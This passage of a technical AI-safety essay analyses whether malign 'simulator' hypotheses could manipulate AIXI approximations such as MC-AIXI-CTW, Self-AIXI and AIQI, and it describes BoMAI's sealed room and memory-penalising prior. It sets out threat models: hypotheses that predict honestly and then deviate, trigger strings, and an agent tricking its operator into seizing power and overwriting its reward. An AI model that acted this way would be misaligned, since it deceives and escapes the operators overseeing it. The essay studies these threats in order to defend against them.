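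The same post argues that a penalty on slow programs would probably not be enough to remove simulators from a richer class. A program could reason about aliens abstractly instead of simulating them in detail, and such a program can be both short and fast. This objection does not apply to context trees, because abstract reasoning also produces intermediate conclusions that later steps depend on, and a tree has nowhere to store them.

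A reply under another post, *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, adds the general condition that a malign hypothesis must use a more efficient prediction algorithm than the learner that contains it. Many practical learners may allow such a hypothesis, but in MC-AIXI-CTW the only learning inside a hypothesis is the counting at its leaves, which the mixture already does for all the trees at once.

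### A window of a few cycles

The first premise also fails because the context is short. In the Pacman test, 96 bits of context cover about 3.7 cycles of 26 bits each. In Kuhn poker, a cycle takes 8 bits and the depth is 42, so the context covers about five cycles. The agent's 5 million cycles in that game produce 40 million bits of history, but a tree can use at most the last 42 bits to choose a leaf.

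The other problems are similar. The longest window is 24 cycles, in the 4 × 4 grid, where a cycle takes only 4 bits. The shortest is about 2.6 cycles, in tic-tac-toe. The separate trees for later bits of a percept are slightly deeper, but only to make room for the percept bits that have already arrived, so all the trees reach back to the same point in the past.

A tree might be able to make up for its lack of storage by using its own output as a scratch pad, since the bits it predicts become part of the context for its next predictions. A sufficiently deep tree could run a small cellular automaton this way, outputting one cell at a time based on the previous generation, which would still be in the context.

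While the agent is learning, however, the bits in the context come from the environment. The agent's real percepts replace whatever a hypothesis would have put on the scratch pad. The automaton hypothesis can keep its weight only if those percepts look like successive generations of that automaton, and in that case the automaton is running in the outside world. During planning, the agent draws imagined percepts from its own model, so a computation could continue there for a while. In Pacman, the planner looks four cycles ahead, so each simulation generates 96 percept bits before the program discards it and starts the next one from the real history.

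The whole world of such an automaton would also have to fit into the context. Xu guesses that an 8 × 8 block of cells might be a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life. That block takes up 64 of the 96 bits, and it would need an immense empty grid to grow into. With an astronomically large $D$, the class would contain automata big enough to have inhabitants, but the tree prior makes such large trees extremely unlikely.

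### Tables of answers

A more serious objection is that a tree does not have to compute anything to do harm. Suppose simulated beings decided what to predict after every possible string of 96 bits. Their decisions would form a table, and a context tree of depth 96 is such a table. The class therefore includes a tree that makes the same predictions as the beings would, to the extent that 96 bits of context determine them.

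This tree has a tiny prior weight. A full tree of depth $D$ has $2^D-1$ nodes that split and no leaves above the maximum depth, so its code has $2^D-1$ bits, which for $D=96$ is about $7.9\times10^{28}$. A program at the top of Xu's range for hosting simulators has only 8,000 bits, and in AIXI's prior it could generate all the entries of the table without additional bits. The tree prior gives a tree no extra weight when a short program can generate its entries.

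Evidence could not make up the difference either. For each bit predicted, another tree can gain at most about one bit on the simplest tree, which is a single leaf. The full tree would therefore need to predict roughly $8\times10^{28}$ bits to catch up, which would take about 2.5 trillion years at a billion bits per second.

Defenders of the objection can reply that nobody needs the full table. The agent will only ever encounter a small fraction of the $2^{96}$ contexts, and a tree that singles out just those is much cheaper. Take a tree whose leaf for some context is at depth $d$, and extend it so that one particular string of $D$ bits gets a leaf of its own. For $d<D$, this adds

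$$2(D-d)-2$$

bits to the code. With $D=96$ the cost is never more than 190 bits, so a table that singles out a thousand contexts costs less than 200,000 bits. That is still expensive compared with Xu's programs, but it is no longer absurd.

Another difficulty for the reply is that the code describes only the shape of a tree, while the entries come from the data. The entry for a context reflects what followed that context earlier, or is the KT estimator's starting value of 1/2 if the context is new. A table can agree with the simulators wherever they predict correctly, but that gives them no influence. Their influence depends on the entries where they would deviate, and the tree prior cannot set those entries in their favor.

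This follows from a symmetry in the prior. The KT estimator's prior density is the same for a probability $\theta$ as for $1-\theta$. If a table makes a harmful prediction at an untested leaf, reversing that prediction gives a tree of the same shape with the same prior weight. The prior does not depend on whether an intelligent being would have chosen one table over the other.

Context trees differ most from AIXI on long predictions. Suppose simulators want the agent to expect one particular 24-bit Pacman percept. If their hypothesis has 1 per cent of the weight in AIXI's mixture and predicts that percept with certainty, the mixture gives it a probability of at least 1 per cent, however long the percept is. A set of context trees that reaches 24 empty leaves gives every possible percept the same probability, $2^{-24}$, or about 1 in 17 million.

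The same symmetry prevents any value of $\theta$ at an empty leaf from dominating its mirror image. About 6.4 per cent of the prior weight belongs to probabilities above 0.99 and another 6.4 per cent to those below 0.01, and the two groups cancel exactly. In the universal prior, many civilisations trying to influence the same prediction in different directions might also cancel out, but Xu thinks this is unlikely to help much. Weight falls exponentially with complexity, so one simple universe might dominate a given decision. Civilisations of equal weight could also take turns, so that each of 100 tried to exert influence 1 per cent of the time.

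The remaining premise about the beings is that they know enough to predict the agent's data. MC-AIXI-CTW is an easier target than AIXI in this respect. Beings in a computable world cannot run the universal prior, but MC-AIXI-CTW ran on an ordinary workstation in 2010, and anyone with the code and the history could compute each of its predictions exactly. Simulated beings still could not use that knowledge, because no hypothesis in the class takes its predictions from them.

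### Deviating at a chosen moment

Simulators in AIXI's mixture can deviate late without lengthening their program, because they decide to deviate while the program runs. A context tree contains no such decision-maker, so any planned change of behaviour has to be part of the tree.

A fixed context tree cannot change its predictions on a particular date. It gives the same prediction whenever the last $D$ bits are the same, so it cannot be accurate in some context a million times and then deviate in that context. Wyeth observes that a complete simulator hypothesis has to specify the moment of intervention. A program can do this in few bits if the moment is important enough to have a short description, but a context tree can describe a moment only by the last $D$ bits.

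A comment under "Some problems with making induction benign" warns that a long period of passive observation would be no defence against a malicious hypothesis, since attackers would design it to diverge late. With context trees, observation does protect the agent in every situation it has met often enough, because a tree that predicts badly there loses weight and its leaves correct themselves.

The simulators' best remaining option is a trigger, a string of $D$ bits that has never occurred and that marks the moment to deviate. The smallest tree that gives one such string its own leaf has $D$ nodes that split. It also has $D-1$ leaves above the maximum depth, which need a symbol each, and two leaves at the maximum depth, which need none. Its code therefore has

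$$D+(D-1)=2D-1$$

bits. For $D=96$ this is 191 bits, or just under 24 bytes, which is near the lower end of Xu's range for a simulator program. So the prior does not make triggers prohibitively expensive.

The plan fails because the trigger string has never occurred, so its leaf has no counts and the tree predicts a 1 with probability 1/2. A tree can single out the moment when its predictions will change, but it cannot specify the new prediction in advance.

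A small example shows how the whole mixture behaves. Suppose actions and percepts are one bit each and $D=1$, so the only context is the current action. The agent has chosen action 0 nine times and received percept 0 each time. It now considers action 1 for the first time. Of the two possible trees, one is a single leaf that ignores the action, and the other has a separate leaf for each action. Both start with a weight of 1/2, and they have predicted the nine percepts equally well, so their weights have not changed.

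| Tree | Weight | Probability of percept 1 after action 0 | Probability of percept 1 after action 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the action | 1/2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Separates the actions | 1/2 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Mixture | | 0.05 | 0.275 |

The KT estimate after nine zeros is (0 + ½)/(9 + 1) = 0.05. After action 1, the mixture averages this with 0.5, which gives 0.275.

More experience with action 0 hardly changes this. After $n$ such cycles, the probability of percept 1 following action 1 is

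$$\frac14+\frac{1}{4(n+1)},$$

which never falls below 1/4. An actual trial has a much larger effect. If the agent takes action 1 once and receives percept 0, the tree that ignores the action gains weight, the empty leaf gets its first count, and the probability of percept 1 falls from 0.275 to about 0.116.

The prediction of 0.275 may be badly wrong. If percept 1 is impossible, the error is far larger than one caused by a simulator hypothesis with 1 per cent of the weight. But the error isn't aimed at a particular outcome, because the empty leaf always moves the prediction towards 1/2, whichever percept would suit a manipulator. The result is an uncertain prediction, whereas a successful simulator would have produced a confident false one.

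The strength of this effect depends on where the new bit is. Suppose the action has two bits, and the agent has chosen 00 nine times with the same results. The trees branch on the most recent bit first. After action 01 the probability of percept 1 is again 0.275, but after action 10 it is about 0.163, because only a quarter of the weight belongs to trees that also split on the second bit. In general, when the history has been this uniform and the first difference is $d$ bits back, the trees deep enough to include that bit have a combined weight of $2^{-d}$. A difference ten bits back would move the prediction only from 0.05 to about 0.0504. A trigger that depends on a distant bit would therefore barely affect the mixture, even if its leaf could hold a confident prediction.

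### How much evidence a confident prediction needs

The example illustrates a general limit. The current context determines one path through the full tree of counts, from the root down to depth $D$. Every context tree in the mixture predicts with the KT estimate at one node on this path. The mixture's prediction is therefore a weighted average of at most $D+1$ KT estimates, so it cannot be more extreme than the most extreme of them.

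Suppose the mixture predicts a 1 with a probability of at least 95 per cent. Then at least one node on the path must have an estimate that high. If this node has recorded $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, the KT formula requires

$$\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1}\ge0.95,\qquad\text{or}\qquad b\ge19a+9.$$

To predict a one with 95 per cent confidence, the agent must have seen at least nine ones in contexts that end the same way as the current one, plus another 19 for every zero it has seen there. A confidence of 99 per cent requires at least 49 ones, and 99.9 per cent requires at least 499. These figures apply to each bit of a percept separately. Percepts simulated during planning count only until that simulation ends.

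In AIXI's mixture, a hypothesis with most of the weight can assign probability one to an event that has never happened. Leike and Hutter rely on this in their environment, which gives zero reward forever after the agent first departs from a given policy. A context tree can represent such a trap if the percepts inside it are recognisable, but an agent that has never departed from the policy has no counts from inside the trap. It will expect some blend of the rewards it has already seen and the even odds of an empty leaf, so it cannot be certain of a punishment it has never experienced.

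The limit depends on each leaf averaging over all values of $\theta$ and on the agent planning with all the trees together. An agent that planned with a single tree whose leaves had fixed probabilities could be confident about something it had never seen.

### What the argument leaves open

At the context depths used in the experiments, no hypothesis can contain reasoning beings. At any depth, the prior gives no extra weight to a table of predictions even if a short program could have produced it, and the mixture can assign high probability to a bit only after that bit has occurred many times in contexts with the same ending. The first result depends on the model class, the second on the prior, and the third on the combination of KT estimators and averaging, so a designer who changed one of these components would have to check the corresponding result again.

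The argument does not rule out regularities that fit into $D$ bits. If the last few cycles predict the next percept well, the agent will eventually learn the pattern, whatever causes it. In the rock-paper-scissors test, an opponent who had just won with rock always played rock again, and the agent learned to exploit this. It would learn the habit just as readily if the opponent had adopted it as bait.

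The evidence that satisfies the 95 per cent rule can also be poor. The nine or more ones only have to come from contexts that share an ending with the current one, and that ending may be very short or even empty. The agent can therefore be confident about a situation it has never met if the most recent bits resemble those of familiar situations. In the two-bit example, the agent was less cautious about action 10 than about action 01 only because of how the actions were encoded.

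The argument also does not protect the agent from beings in its real environment. Someone who controls the agent's percepts could show it a 1 in the same context nine times in a row, or a few more if some of the weight is on trees that do not yet predict a 1. Once the agent was 95 per cent confident of another 1, the manipulator could switch to a 0 when it mattered. Simulators in the universal prior would use the same strategy, but this manipulator has to exist in the agent's world and have access to its sensors.

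## The case that this is safety only through weakness

The limits that keep simulated beings out of a context tree also keep out things that a capable agent would need. A hypothesis that cannot represent a world and its inhabitants cannot represent our world or the people in it. On this view, MC-AIXI-CTW is free of simulators only because it is too weak to contain them, and every improvement to its model class weakens this protection.

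### What the restrictions cost

Veness and colleagues did not expect their agent to handle real images or sound, for which its 96-bit context is too small. That context holds 12 characters of text in a standard 8-bit encoding, or about an eighth of a 28 × 28 pixel black-and-white picture.

The short context also keeps MC-AIXI-CTW from learning some patterns that a simple program can produce. Suppose each percept consists of a new random bit and a copy of the random bit from 100 cycles earlier. A few lines of code describe this environment, so AIXI would soon predict every copied bit. A cycle takes at least 3 bits, so a 96-bit context covers at most 32 cycles, and those cycles contain no information about the next copied bit. MC-AIXI-CTW will therefore predict the copied bits no better than chance, however long it runs.

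The prior causes a different weakness, which a longer context would not fix. Suppose each percept has 20 random observation bits followed by a reward bit, which is 1 if an odd number of the observation bits are ones. All the relevant bits are in the context, but a tree can represent the rule only as a table with $2^{20}$ leaves, about a million, and the agent has to learn each entry separately. After a million cycles, nearly 40 per cent of observations would still be new, and the agent would have to guess the reward. AIXI's mixture includes a short program for the rule from the start. The tree prior gives such a rule no advantage, which keeps out a simulator's table of answers but also makes simple rules extremely slow to learn.

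Other agents are even harder to model. A context tree can capture an opponent's habit if it shows within a few cycles, but it cannot represent an opponent who studies the agent for hundreds of rounds and then changes tactics. Meulemans and colleagues argue that an agent interacting with others needs models of this kind, because the others are also learning and predicting it. Their theoretical agent therefore starts from a class that covers all computable universes, including those that contain similar agents. Such an agent needs hypotheses that contain reasoning beings to do its job.

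Designers also have an ongoing reason to lift restrictions. In *The World Is Bigger!*, a paper about agents that never stop learning, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) point out that explicit limits on an agent's capacity reduce the benefit of scaling it up, and scaling has been a major source of progress in machine learning.

How much protection an approximation of AIXI retains depends on whether its hypotheses can keep state beyond a fixed window, whether they can compute at length between percepts, and whether a short description gives them a high weight. AIXI's hypotheses have all three properties, while those of MC-AIXI-CTW have none, except that the counts at their leaves keep some state beyond the window. The arguments that exclude simulators from context trees don't apply to an approximation with all three properties, though it may still contain no simulators.

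### Larger trees

Veness and colleagues suggest several ways to enlarge the class. The simplest removes the limit on tree depth, as Willems did for data compression in 1998. The memory required grows no faster than before, though in the worst case the time to predict one bit grows with the length of the history. A tree can then consult any earlier bit, but only by branching on all the bits in between. In the example of the copied bit, 200 random bits separate the original from its copy, so a tree would need $2^{200}$ branches to use it. Trees of unlimited depth still do no computation, and a tree with $k$ leaves takes $2k-1$ bits to encode, however simple the rule behind its entries. Removing the limit therefore gives the agent little useful memory and no computation that could run a simulator.

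A second, more powerful proposal is to have each branching point in the tree test a predicate, which is a yes-or-no question about the whole history, instead of the next bit back. "Was the random bit 100 cycles ago a 1?" is a single predicate, so a tree that branches once can predict the copied bit. The efficient recursion for averaging over all trees still works.

A predicate can be any function that returns true or false, so the richness of the model class depends on which predicates the designer supplies. In principle, one could run a simulated world and report whether its inhabitants forecast a 1. The tree prior depends on the number of branches, not on how much computation a predicate does. A tree that tests only the predicate at its root has the code 100 and a weight of 1/8, whether that predicate checks the last bit or simulates a civilisation.

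Such a predicate would also defeat the limit on confident predictions. MC-AIXI-CTW needs at least nine ones in similar contexts before it can predict another with 95 per cent confidence. With this predicate, every occasion on which the beings forecast a 1 would count as a similar context, so they could build the record the KT estimator requires by forecasting honestly until a false forecast would matter. If they have forecast a 1 on 1,000 occasions and always been right, the leaf predicts a 1 with probability 1,000.5/1,001, or about 99.95 per cent. If their next forecast of a 1 is false, the tree still predicts a 1 with the same confidence.

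In *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions*, Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng (2022) built Φ-AIXI-CTW, an agent of this type. It starts with a large set of predicates written in a formal logic and discards those that don't help predict rewards. The values of the remaining predicates form an abstract state. Context trees with KT estimators at the leaves then predict the next state and reward from the current state and action, and ρUCT chooses the actions. The researchers tested the agent on four small problems and on controlling an epidemic in a large contact network, a much harder task than the original agent's test problems.

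The predicates in Φ-AIXI-CTW can summarise the entire history, and the system evaluates them with a reasoning engine that includes a theorem prover. Its hypotheses can therefore have long memory and do substantial computation, as far as the predicates allow. The hypotheses are unlikely to include simulators because people supply the predicates, or the rules for generating them, and probably won't include a simulated civilisation. This protection depends on which predicates or rules people supply, but they can at least inspect them.

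*Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (2023) lets the list grow while the agent runs. An outside source, such as a human expert, supplies new knowledge, which the system turns into new candidate models of the environment. The resulting agent, DynamicHedgeAIXI, has performance guarantees relative to the best available sequence of models, and it too learned to control epidemics. Because the model class is open, no single argument about it can rule out simulators for good. Someone would have to check each addition, and a corrupted source could add a harmful model directly.

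### From trees to programs

Other approximations keep AIXI's programs but limit the effort spent on them. Veness and colleagues mention an algorithm by Sergey Pankov (2008) that draws programs at random, with frequencies that match their weights in the universal prior. The programs have memory and can compute at length, and shorter ones are drawn more often. In practice, the method is unlikely to find long programs. Even at the bottom of Xu's range, a simulator program has 80 bits. At a billion draws per second, a particular program of that length would take about 38 million years to turn up on average. A true model of comparable length would take just as long, so the sampler misses useful hypotheses as well as dangerous ones.

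This barrier weakens as computers improve. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that effective computing power, which combines better hardware, higher spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If a sampler benefited in full, it could reach programs about 3.3 bits longer each year, and after less than eight years of such growth the 38 million years would shrink to one. Running a simulated world until intelligent life evolved would still be infeasible, so the limit on running time would then provide most of the protection.

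In each cycle, Hutter's AIXI*tl* runs all programs up to length $l$ for up to $t$ steps and follows the one with the highest provable lower bound on its value. It is computable but far too slow to use, since a single decision with $l=80$ and $t=10^6$ would take about $10^{30}$ steps. The limits on length and time also provide less safety than they appear to, because they apply to the programs that choose actions, while Hutter's definition measures the value of those actions by expected reward under the full universal mixture. If simulators distort that mixture, they also distort the standard used to compare AIXI*tl*'s programs.

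Neural networks offer a practical route to richer classes. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, generated random programs, ran them on a universal machine, and trained networks to predict the outputs. A network that did this perfectly would predict like a mixture over the programs, weighted by how often they appeared in training. Since some programs never stop, the researchers define a computable version of the universal prior,

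$$M_{s,L,n}(x)=\sum_{p:\;\ell(p)\le L,\;U^s(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)},$$

for strings $x$ of up to $n$ symbols. The sum covers every program $p$ of at most $L$ bits whose output begins with $x$ after at most $s$ steps. Within these caps, hypotheses can store information and compute, and short ones get more weight. As the caps rise, $M_{s,L,n}$ approaches the universal prior.

Larger networks learned better, and large Transformers trained on program outputs transferred what they had learned to other tasks. When trained on data from randomly drawn context trees up to 24 levels deep, the largest Transformers and LSTMs (an older type of network with a running memory) matched the predictions of context tree weighting, which is optimal for such data. So a network can predict just like MC-AIXI-CTW's predictor on one kind of data without sharing its limits on other data.

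These networks are predictors, not agents, but Meulemans and colleagues propose their own theoretical agent as a model of current AI agents built on large pretrained networks, since both kinds of agent predict actions and percepts together. The comparison concerns what each system predicts, so it gives no evidence about whether any existing network represents simulator hypotheses.

### New universal agents

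In *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2023) define Self-AIXI, a theoretical successor to AIXI that replaces exhaustive planning with learning about itself. It has a mixture over environments and a mixture over policies, and it updates the policy mixture by predicting its own actions. In each cycle it picks the action with the highest expected reward, assuming its later actions will follow the policy mixture. Catt and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions, its performance converges to AIXI's. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) adds that the agent must still explore enough to learn a correct model of the world.

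In its ideal form, Self-AIXI inherits AIXI's exposure to simulators and adds a second place where they might appear, the policy class. If that class contains all computable policies, some of them contain reasoning beings, who could predict the agent's actions accurately and then deviate. The version that Catt and colleagues ran used context trees and Monte Carlo search. It beat a comparable approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two others. Its hypotheses had none of the three properties, so a universal agent and its working approximation can differ completely in this respect even though they share a name and a design.

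Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, describe an agent, AIQI, that has no model of the environment. It uses a mixture of hypotheses that predict only the total reward over the next $H$ cycles, given the history and the next action. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction and sometimes acts at random. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI eventually comes as close to optimal as its settings require, provided its hypothesis class contains the true distribution of its own future rewards. They also repair the proof for Self-AIXI by adding random exploration, which removes the need for an assumption that Catt and colleagues had not justified.

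Dropping the environment model does not remove simulators, because a program that predicts rewards can contain reasoning beings as easily as one that predicts percepts. The beings might have more direct influence over the agent, since a false prediction of the total reward would immediately affect its choice of action. Evidence against them would also arrive more slowly. The total reward over $H$ cycles is known only after those cycles have passed, so AIQI rotates among at least $H$ separate mixtures, and each receives one result per rotation. With $H=100$, each mixture has received at most 10,000 results after a million cycles. Kim and Lee tested a computable version of AIQI, and they hope AIQI will help clarify which ingredients of universal agents matter for safety.

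The following table compares the approaches. "Depends" means that the answer is set by the questions or models that people supply.

| Approach | Status | State beyond a fixed window | Long computation between percepts | High weight for short descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC-AIXI-CTW | Implemented | Only counts | No | No |
| Trees of unlimited depth | Proposed for the agent | Yes, by lookup | No | No |
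| Predicate trees | Proposed | Depends | Depends | No, but complex predicates cost nothing extra |
| Φ-AIXI-CTW | Implemented | Depends | Depends | No, but complex predicates cost nothing extra |
| DynamicHedgeAIXI | Implemented | Depends | Depends | Depends |
| Program sampling | Algorithm for short programs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AIXI*tl* | Computable but impractical | Yes | Up to $t$ steps for policies, unlimited in the mixture | Yes, in the mixture |
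| Networks trained on program outputs | Implemented as predictors | Within the caps | Within the caps | Yes |
| Self-AIXI | Theoretical, with a context-tree version | Yes (only counts in the tree version) | Yes (no in the tree version) | Yes (no in the tree version) |
| AIQI | Theoretical, with a computable version | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a simplicity prior |
| Agent of Meulemans and colleagues | Theoretical | Yes | Yes | Yes |

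The table largely supports the charge of weakness. The agents with universal classes have all three properties but exist only in theory. Some working agents go beyond context trees, but only by using material that people chose. No working agent in the table combines a broad, automatically generated class of programs with a guarantee against simulators.

### One per cent of a universal class

A designer might hope to keep context trees for most purposes and add a richer class as a small supplement. Mixtures make this easy. If $\xi_{\text{tree}}$ is the mixture over context trees and $\xi_U$ is the universal mixture, then

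$$\xi=0.99\,\xi_{\text{tree}}+0.01\,\xi_U$$

is a mixture over both classes together. Veness and colleagues recommend combining mixtures in this way as a principled method of making agents more general.

With the supplement, each universal hypothesis has a hundredth of its former weight, as if its program were $\log_2 100$, or about 6.6 bits, longer. This raises the bound on AIXI's total prediction error by only $\ln 100$, or about 4.6. In the example with 20 observation bits, the trees lose about one bit per cycle because they predict the reward no better than chance, so a 200-bit program that encodes the rule would outweigh them after about 207 cycles instead of 200.

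Simulator hypotheses also incur a penalty of only 6.6 bits, and their weight relative to the true model within the universal class does not change. The limit on confident predictions also disappears, because the combined mixture no longer consists only of KT estimates. If the universal part predicts the data a total of 10 bits better than the trees, it holds 91 per cent of the combined weight, and the agent is close to AIXI.

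Reducing the share to one part in a million raises the penalty to about 20 bits, and reducing it to one part in a trillion raises the penalty to about 40. Xu estimates that simulators could gain 30 to 40 bits just by concentrating on important decisions. A far smaller share would delay the simulators for longer, but it would delay every useful program by the same amount.

The trees can lose control even where they predict well, because they have to learn the probabilities at their leaves. Suppose a tree with 1,000 leaves describes the environment exactly. After a million observations spread evenly over the leaves, the KT estimators have lost about 5 bits per leaf, or 5,000 bits in all, compared with a hypothesis that had the correct probabilities from the start. If a program of a few hundred bits specifies the whole environment, it will have overtaken the trees long before then. A simulator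 program of similar length that had predicted equally well would have overtaken them too.

Nobody can run the full universal mixture, but the same arithmetic applies to any class a designer can add to a mixture. Excluding simulators from one component gives no protection if another allows them.

### Is there a middle ground?

Some of MC-AIXI-CTW's weakness is unnecessary for its safety, because a model class can be richer than context trees and still be too small to contain simulators. For example, a class could consist of small machines, each with 200 bits of memory and a few thousand steps of computation per percept. One of them could store the last 100 random bits and predict every copied bit. Another could check whether an observation has an odd number of ones, and a third could remember for a million cycles that a door is locked. These machines can remember and calculate in ways that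 MC-AIXI-CTW cannot, but they can no more hold a populated world than a 96-bit context can.

It is not yet known whether this gap extends to agents that are useful in the wider world. The capped prior $M_{s,L,n}$ is one candidate for a middle ground. Catt and colleagues mention another, a class of relatively simple environments that a computer can handle in polynomial time and that contains its own mixture. A third is a predicate tree whose questions take little compute to evaluate and can be inspected.

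To show that such a class is safe, someone would have to prove a minimum for the memory, time or program length that a manipulative reasoner needs. Xu's estimate of program length does not establish such a minimum, and a time limit might still allow programs that reason abstractly instead of simulating a world.

A proof of safety would be of little use if the caps on memory and time also excluded good models of the environment. For a warehouse robot, a good model may need much less computation than a dangerous hypothesis. The difference is smaller for an agent that deals with people, because predicting a person well may take reasoning comparable to the person's own. Defenders of a middle ground can answer that a model of a person is not a simulator hypothesis in the relevant sense, since it has to match that person's behaviour and the person need not have any interest in steering the agent.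 This is a fair distinction, but the caps do not enforce it. They limit how much a hypothesis can compute, and a harmless reasoner may need as much computation as a harmful one.

Lowering the weight of suspicious programs is a weaker measure than excluding them. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that drawing programs from almost any computable distribution still gives a universal prior, as long as every finite program has a positive probability and that probability tends to zero as programs get longer. The new prior is the standard one for a different universal machine. Reweighting can still help if it reliably favours true models over simulators, as BoMAI's penalty on memory is meant to do, but showing this requires an argument about relative weights.

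The limits would also have to stay in place, but raising $s$, $L$ and $n$ is the natural way to improve a predictor based on $M_{s,L,n}$, and it leads back to the universal prior. A designer would need to know how high the limits can go before simulators start to fit within them, and stop short of that point even if performance were still improving.

Finally, a guarantee for the ideal mixture would have to carry over to the system that people actually train. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, show how far the two can differ. They consider a predictor whose average loss, in bits over a whole sequence, exceeds that of the ideal mixture by at most $\eta$. In an environment with prior weight $w$, its total squared error can still be as large as a constant times

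$$\log_2\frac1w+\frac{\eta}{w}.$$

The second term can be very large when $w$ is small, but the extra error averaged over all environments according to the prior is only of order $\eta$.

Li and Teng's proof uses a history that is rare under the mixture. Suppose its probability is $2^{-20}$, about one in a million, and $\eta$ is 0.01 bits. After that history, a predictor could replace more than 10,000 predictions with coin flips, or give 99 per cent probability to the wrong bit more than 1,500 times, and stay within the allowed loss. Li and Teng do not claim that training produces such errors deliberately, and their average-case result explains why a trained predictor may do well on most tasks. But a low average loss cannot show that a network is safe in rare situations, even if the capped mixture it imitates contains no simulators. This matters more if the agent is used where those situations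 are common. If deployment makes some environments up to $C$ times as likely as they were in training, the bound on the average error grows to the order of $\log C+C\eta$.

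## The case for proof: what BoMAI guarantees and how

BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence) has a model class large enough to contain the real world, and its safety depends on a theorem about which of those models it ends up using. By contrast, a cap on memory or running time makes a model class safe only if someone can prove that no manipulative reasoner fits within the limit. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) prove that under two main assumptions BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor and has no incentive to influence the world outside its room. The paper extends their 2020 conference paper.

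Cohen and colleagues call BoMAI "wildly intractable" because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives. They defend the work by comparing it with minimax, an exact but impractical method of searching a game to its end, which came long before the game-playing program AlphaZero. They hope that once someone finds a practical route to general intelligence, designers will be able to build BoMAI's safety features into it. On this view, a safety argument should cover an agent capable enough to be dangerous, which MC-AIXI-CTW is not.

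Cohen and colleagues want to remove a danger that comes from reward. AIXI's model class includes the true hypothesis that its reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. Once AIXI is confident of this, its best plan may be to seize control of the key and neutralise anyone who could take it back. Cohen and colleagues call an agent without such incentives "unambitious".

### The room, the episode and the mentor

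BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. In each timestep it displays a short text on a screen, and the operator replies with a text and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode lasts $m$ timesteps. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the computer fills the remaining timesteps with blank observations and rewards of 0 before the door opens. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it, and the door then locks again.

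BoMAI is myopic, meaning that it chooses actions to maximise only the current episode's reward. Its actions can affect the outside world only through the operator, after the door has opened, and by then all of that episode's rewards are fixed. Suppose that at step 40 of a 100-step episode BoMAI persuades the operator to leave and build it a robot army. It loses the rewards of the last 60 steps, and the army can raise only the rewards of later episodes, which BoMAI ignores when choosing its current actions.

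This argument requires a room that information cannot leave. Cohen and colleagues sketch one in which the operator sits in a glass box and types by blocking laser beams. Two layers of near-vacuum, two of concrete and an outer Faraday cage surround the box. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation. They think a nation or a large company could afford this, and that it would be less dangerous for the operator than coal mining.

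At the start of each episode, BoMAI picks its maximum a posteriori (MAP) model, the hypothesis with the highest posterior weight, and plans as if it were true. In some episodes it instead lets a human mentor, who is not the operator, choose all the actions. Cohen explained why BoMAI needs a mentor in the discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, the 2019 forum post that presented an early version of BoMAI. An agent that explored out of its own curiosity would have to try even killing everyone, in case that turned out to be a "weird cheat code".

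The probability that the mentor takes over an episode is

$$p_{\text{exp}}=\min\{1,\ \eta\cdot\mathrm{IG}\},$$

where $\eta$ is a positive constant and $\mathrm{IG}$ is the expected information gain. This is the amount by which BoMAI expects an episode with the mentor to change its beliefs about the world and about the mentor's policy, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. If two models are equally likely and the episode would settle which is right, the gain is 1 bit. If BoMAI is already 99 per cent sure of one of them, the gain is only about 0.08 bits. With $\eta=0.5$, the mentor would take over with a probability of 50 per cent in the first case and 4 per cent in the second.

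### Two models that experience cannot separate

The sealed room makes outside events irrelevant to the current reward, but BoMAI still has to learn this. It could fail to do so because the reward is a number in a computer's memory, and someone could change that number later.

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019), an earlier version of the work, compares two models. One predicts the reward that the operator enters, and the other predicts the reward that the computer's memory will contain a year later. Their predictions are the same as long as nobody tampers with the memory, so experience never favours one over the other. But they lead to very different plans. Under the second model, the best plan is for BoMAI to trick the operator into starting something outside that will gain power and overwrite the memory with maximum rewards.

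This second model is dangerous because of what it predicts about actions BoMAI has not yet taken, as in the trap Leike and Hutter constructed for AIXI, and not because it contains scheming beings. BoMAI cannot test those predictions against its existing data, so the weight it gives them depends on its prior.

### A prior that charges for memory

Each of BoMAI's models is a Turing machine that reads actions from one tape and random bits from another, and writes observations and rewards to a third. It also has two work tapes for memory, one limited to $\ell$ cells and the other unlimited.

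During an episode, the machine can read actions and write output, but it cannot move along the unlimited tape. Between episodes, it can use the unlimited tape for any length of time, but it cannot write output.

These phases match the sealed room. A model can compute what has happened in the outside world after the episode is over. During the episode it has to track only the room, which has a limited number of states, so a limited tape is enough. But the model that predicts the memory a year later has to compute what the current episode's actions will lead to outside before it can output a reward, using only the $\ell$ cells.

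Cohen and colleagues then make those cells expensive. For the $k$-th Turing machine, with $S_k$ internal states and a tape of $\ell$ cells, they define

$$\mathrm{Space}=\ell+\log_2 S_k,\qquad w\ \propto\ \frac{1}{S_k^2\,N_{S_k}}\;\beta^{\,\mathrm{Space}},$$

where $w$ is the prior weight, $N_S$ is the number of machines with $S$ states, and $\beta$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The fraction favours simple machines. The power of $\beta$ penalises memory, and the term $\log_2 S_k$ stops a machine from avoiding the penalty by storing information in its internal states. With $\beta=0.01$, a model that needs 50 more cells than an otherwise similar one starts with $10^{100}$ times less weight.

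This prior does not penalise running time. The 2019 version penalised the number of computation steps per episode, and several objections to BoMAI concern that earlier penalty.

### What counts as benign

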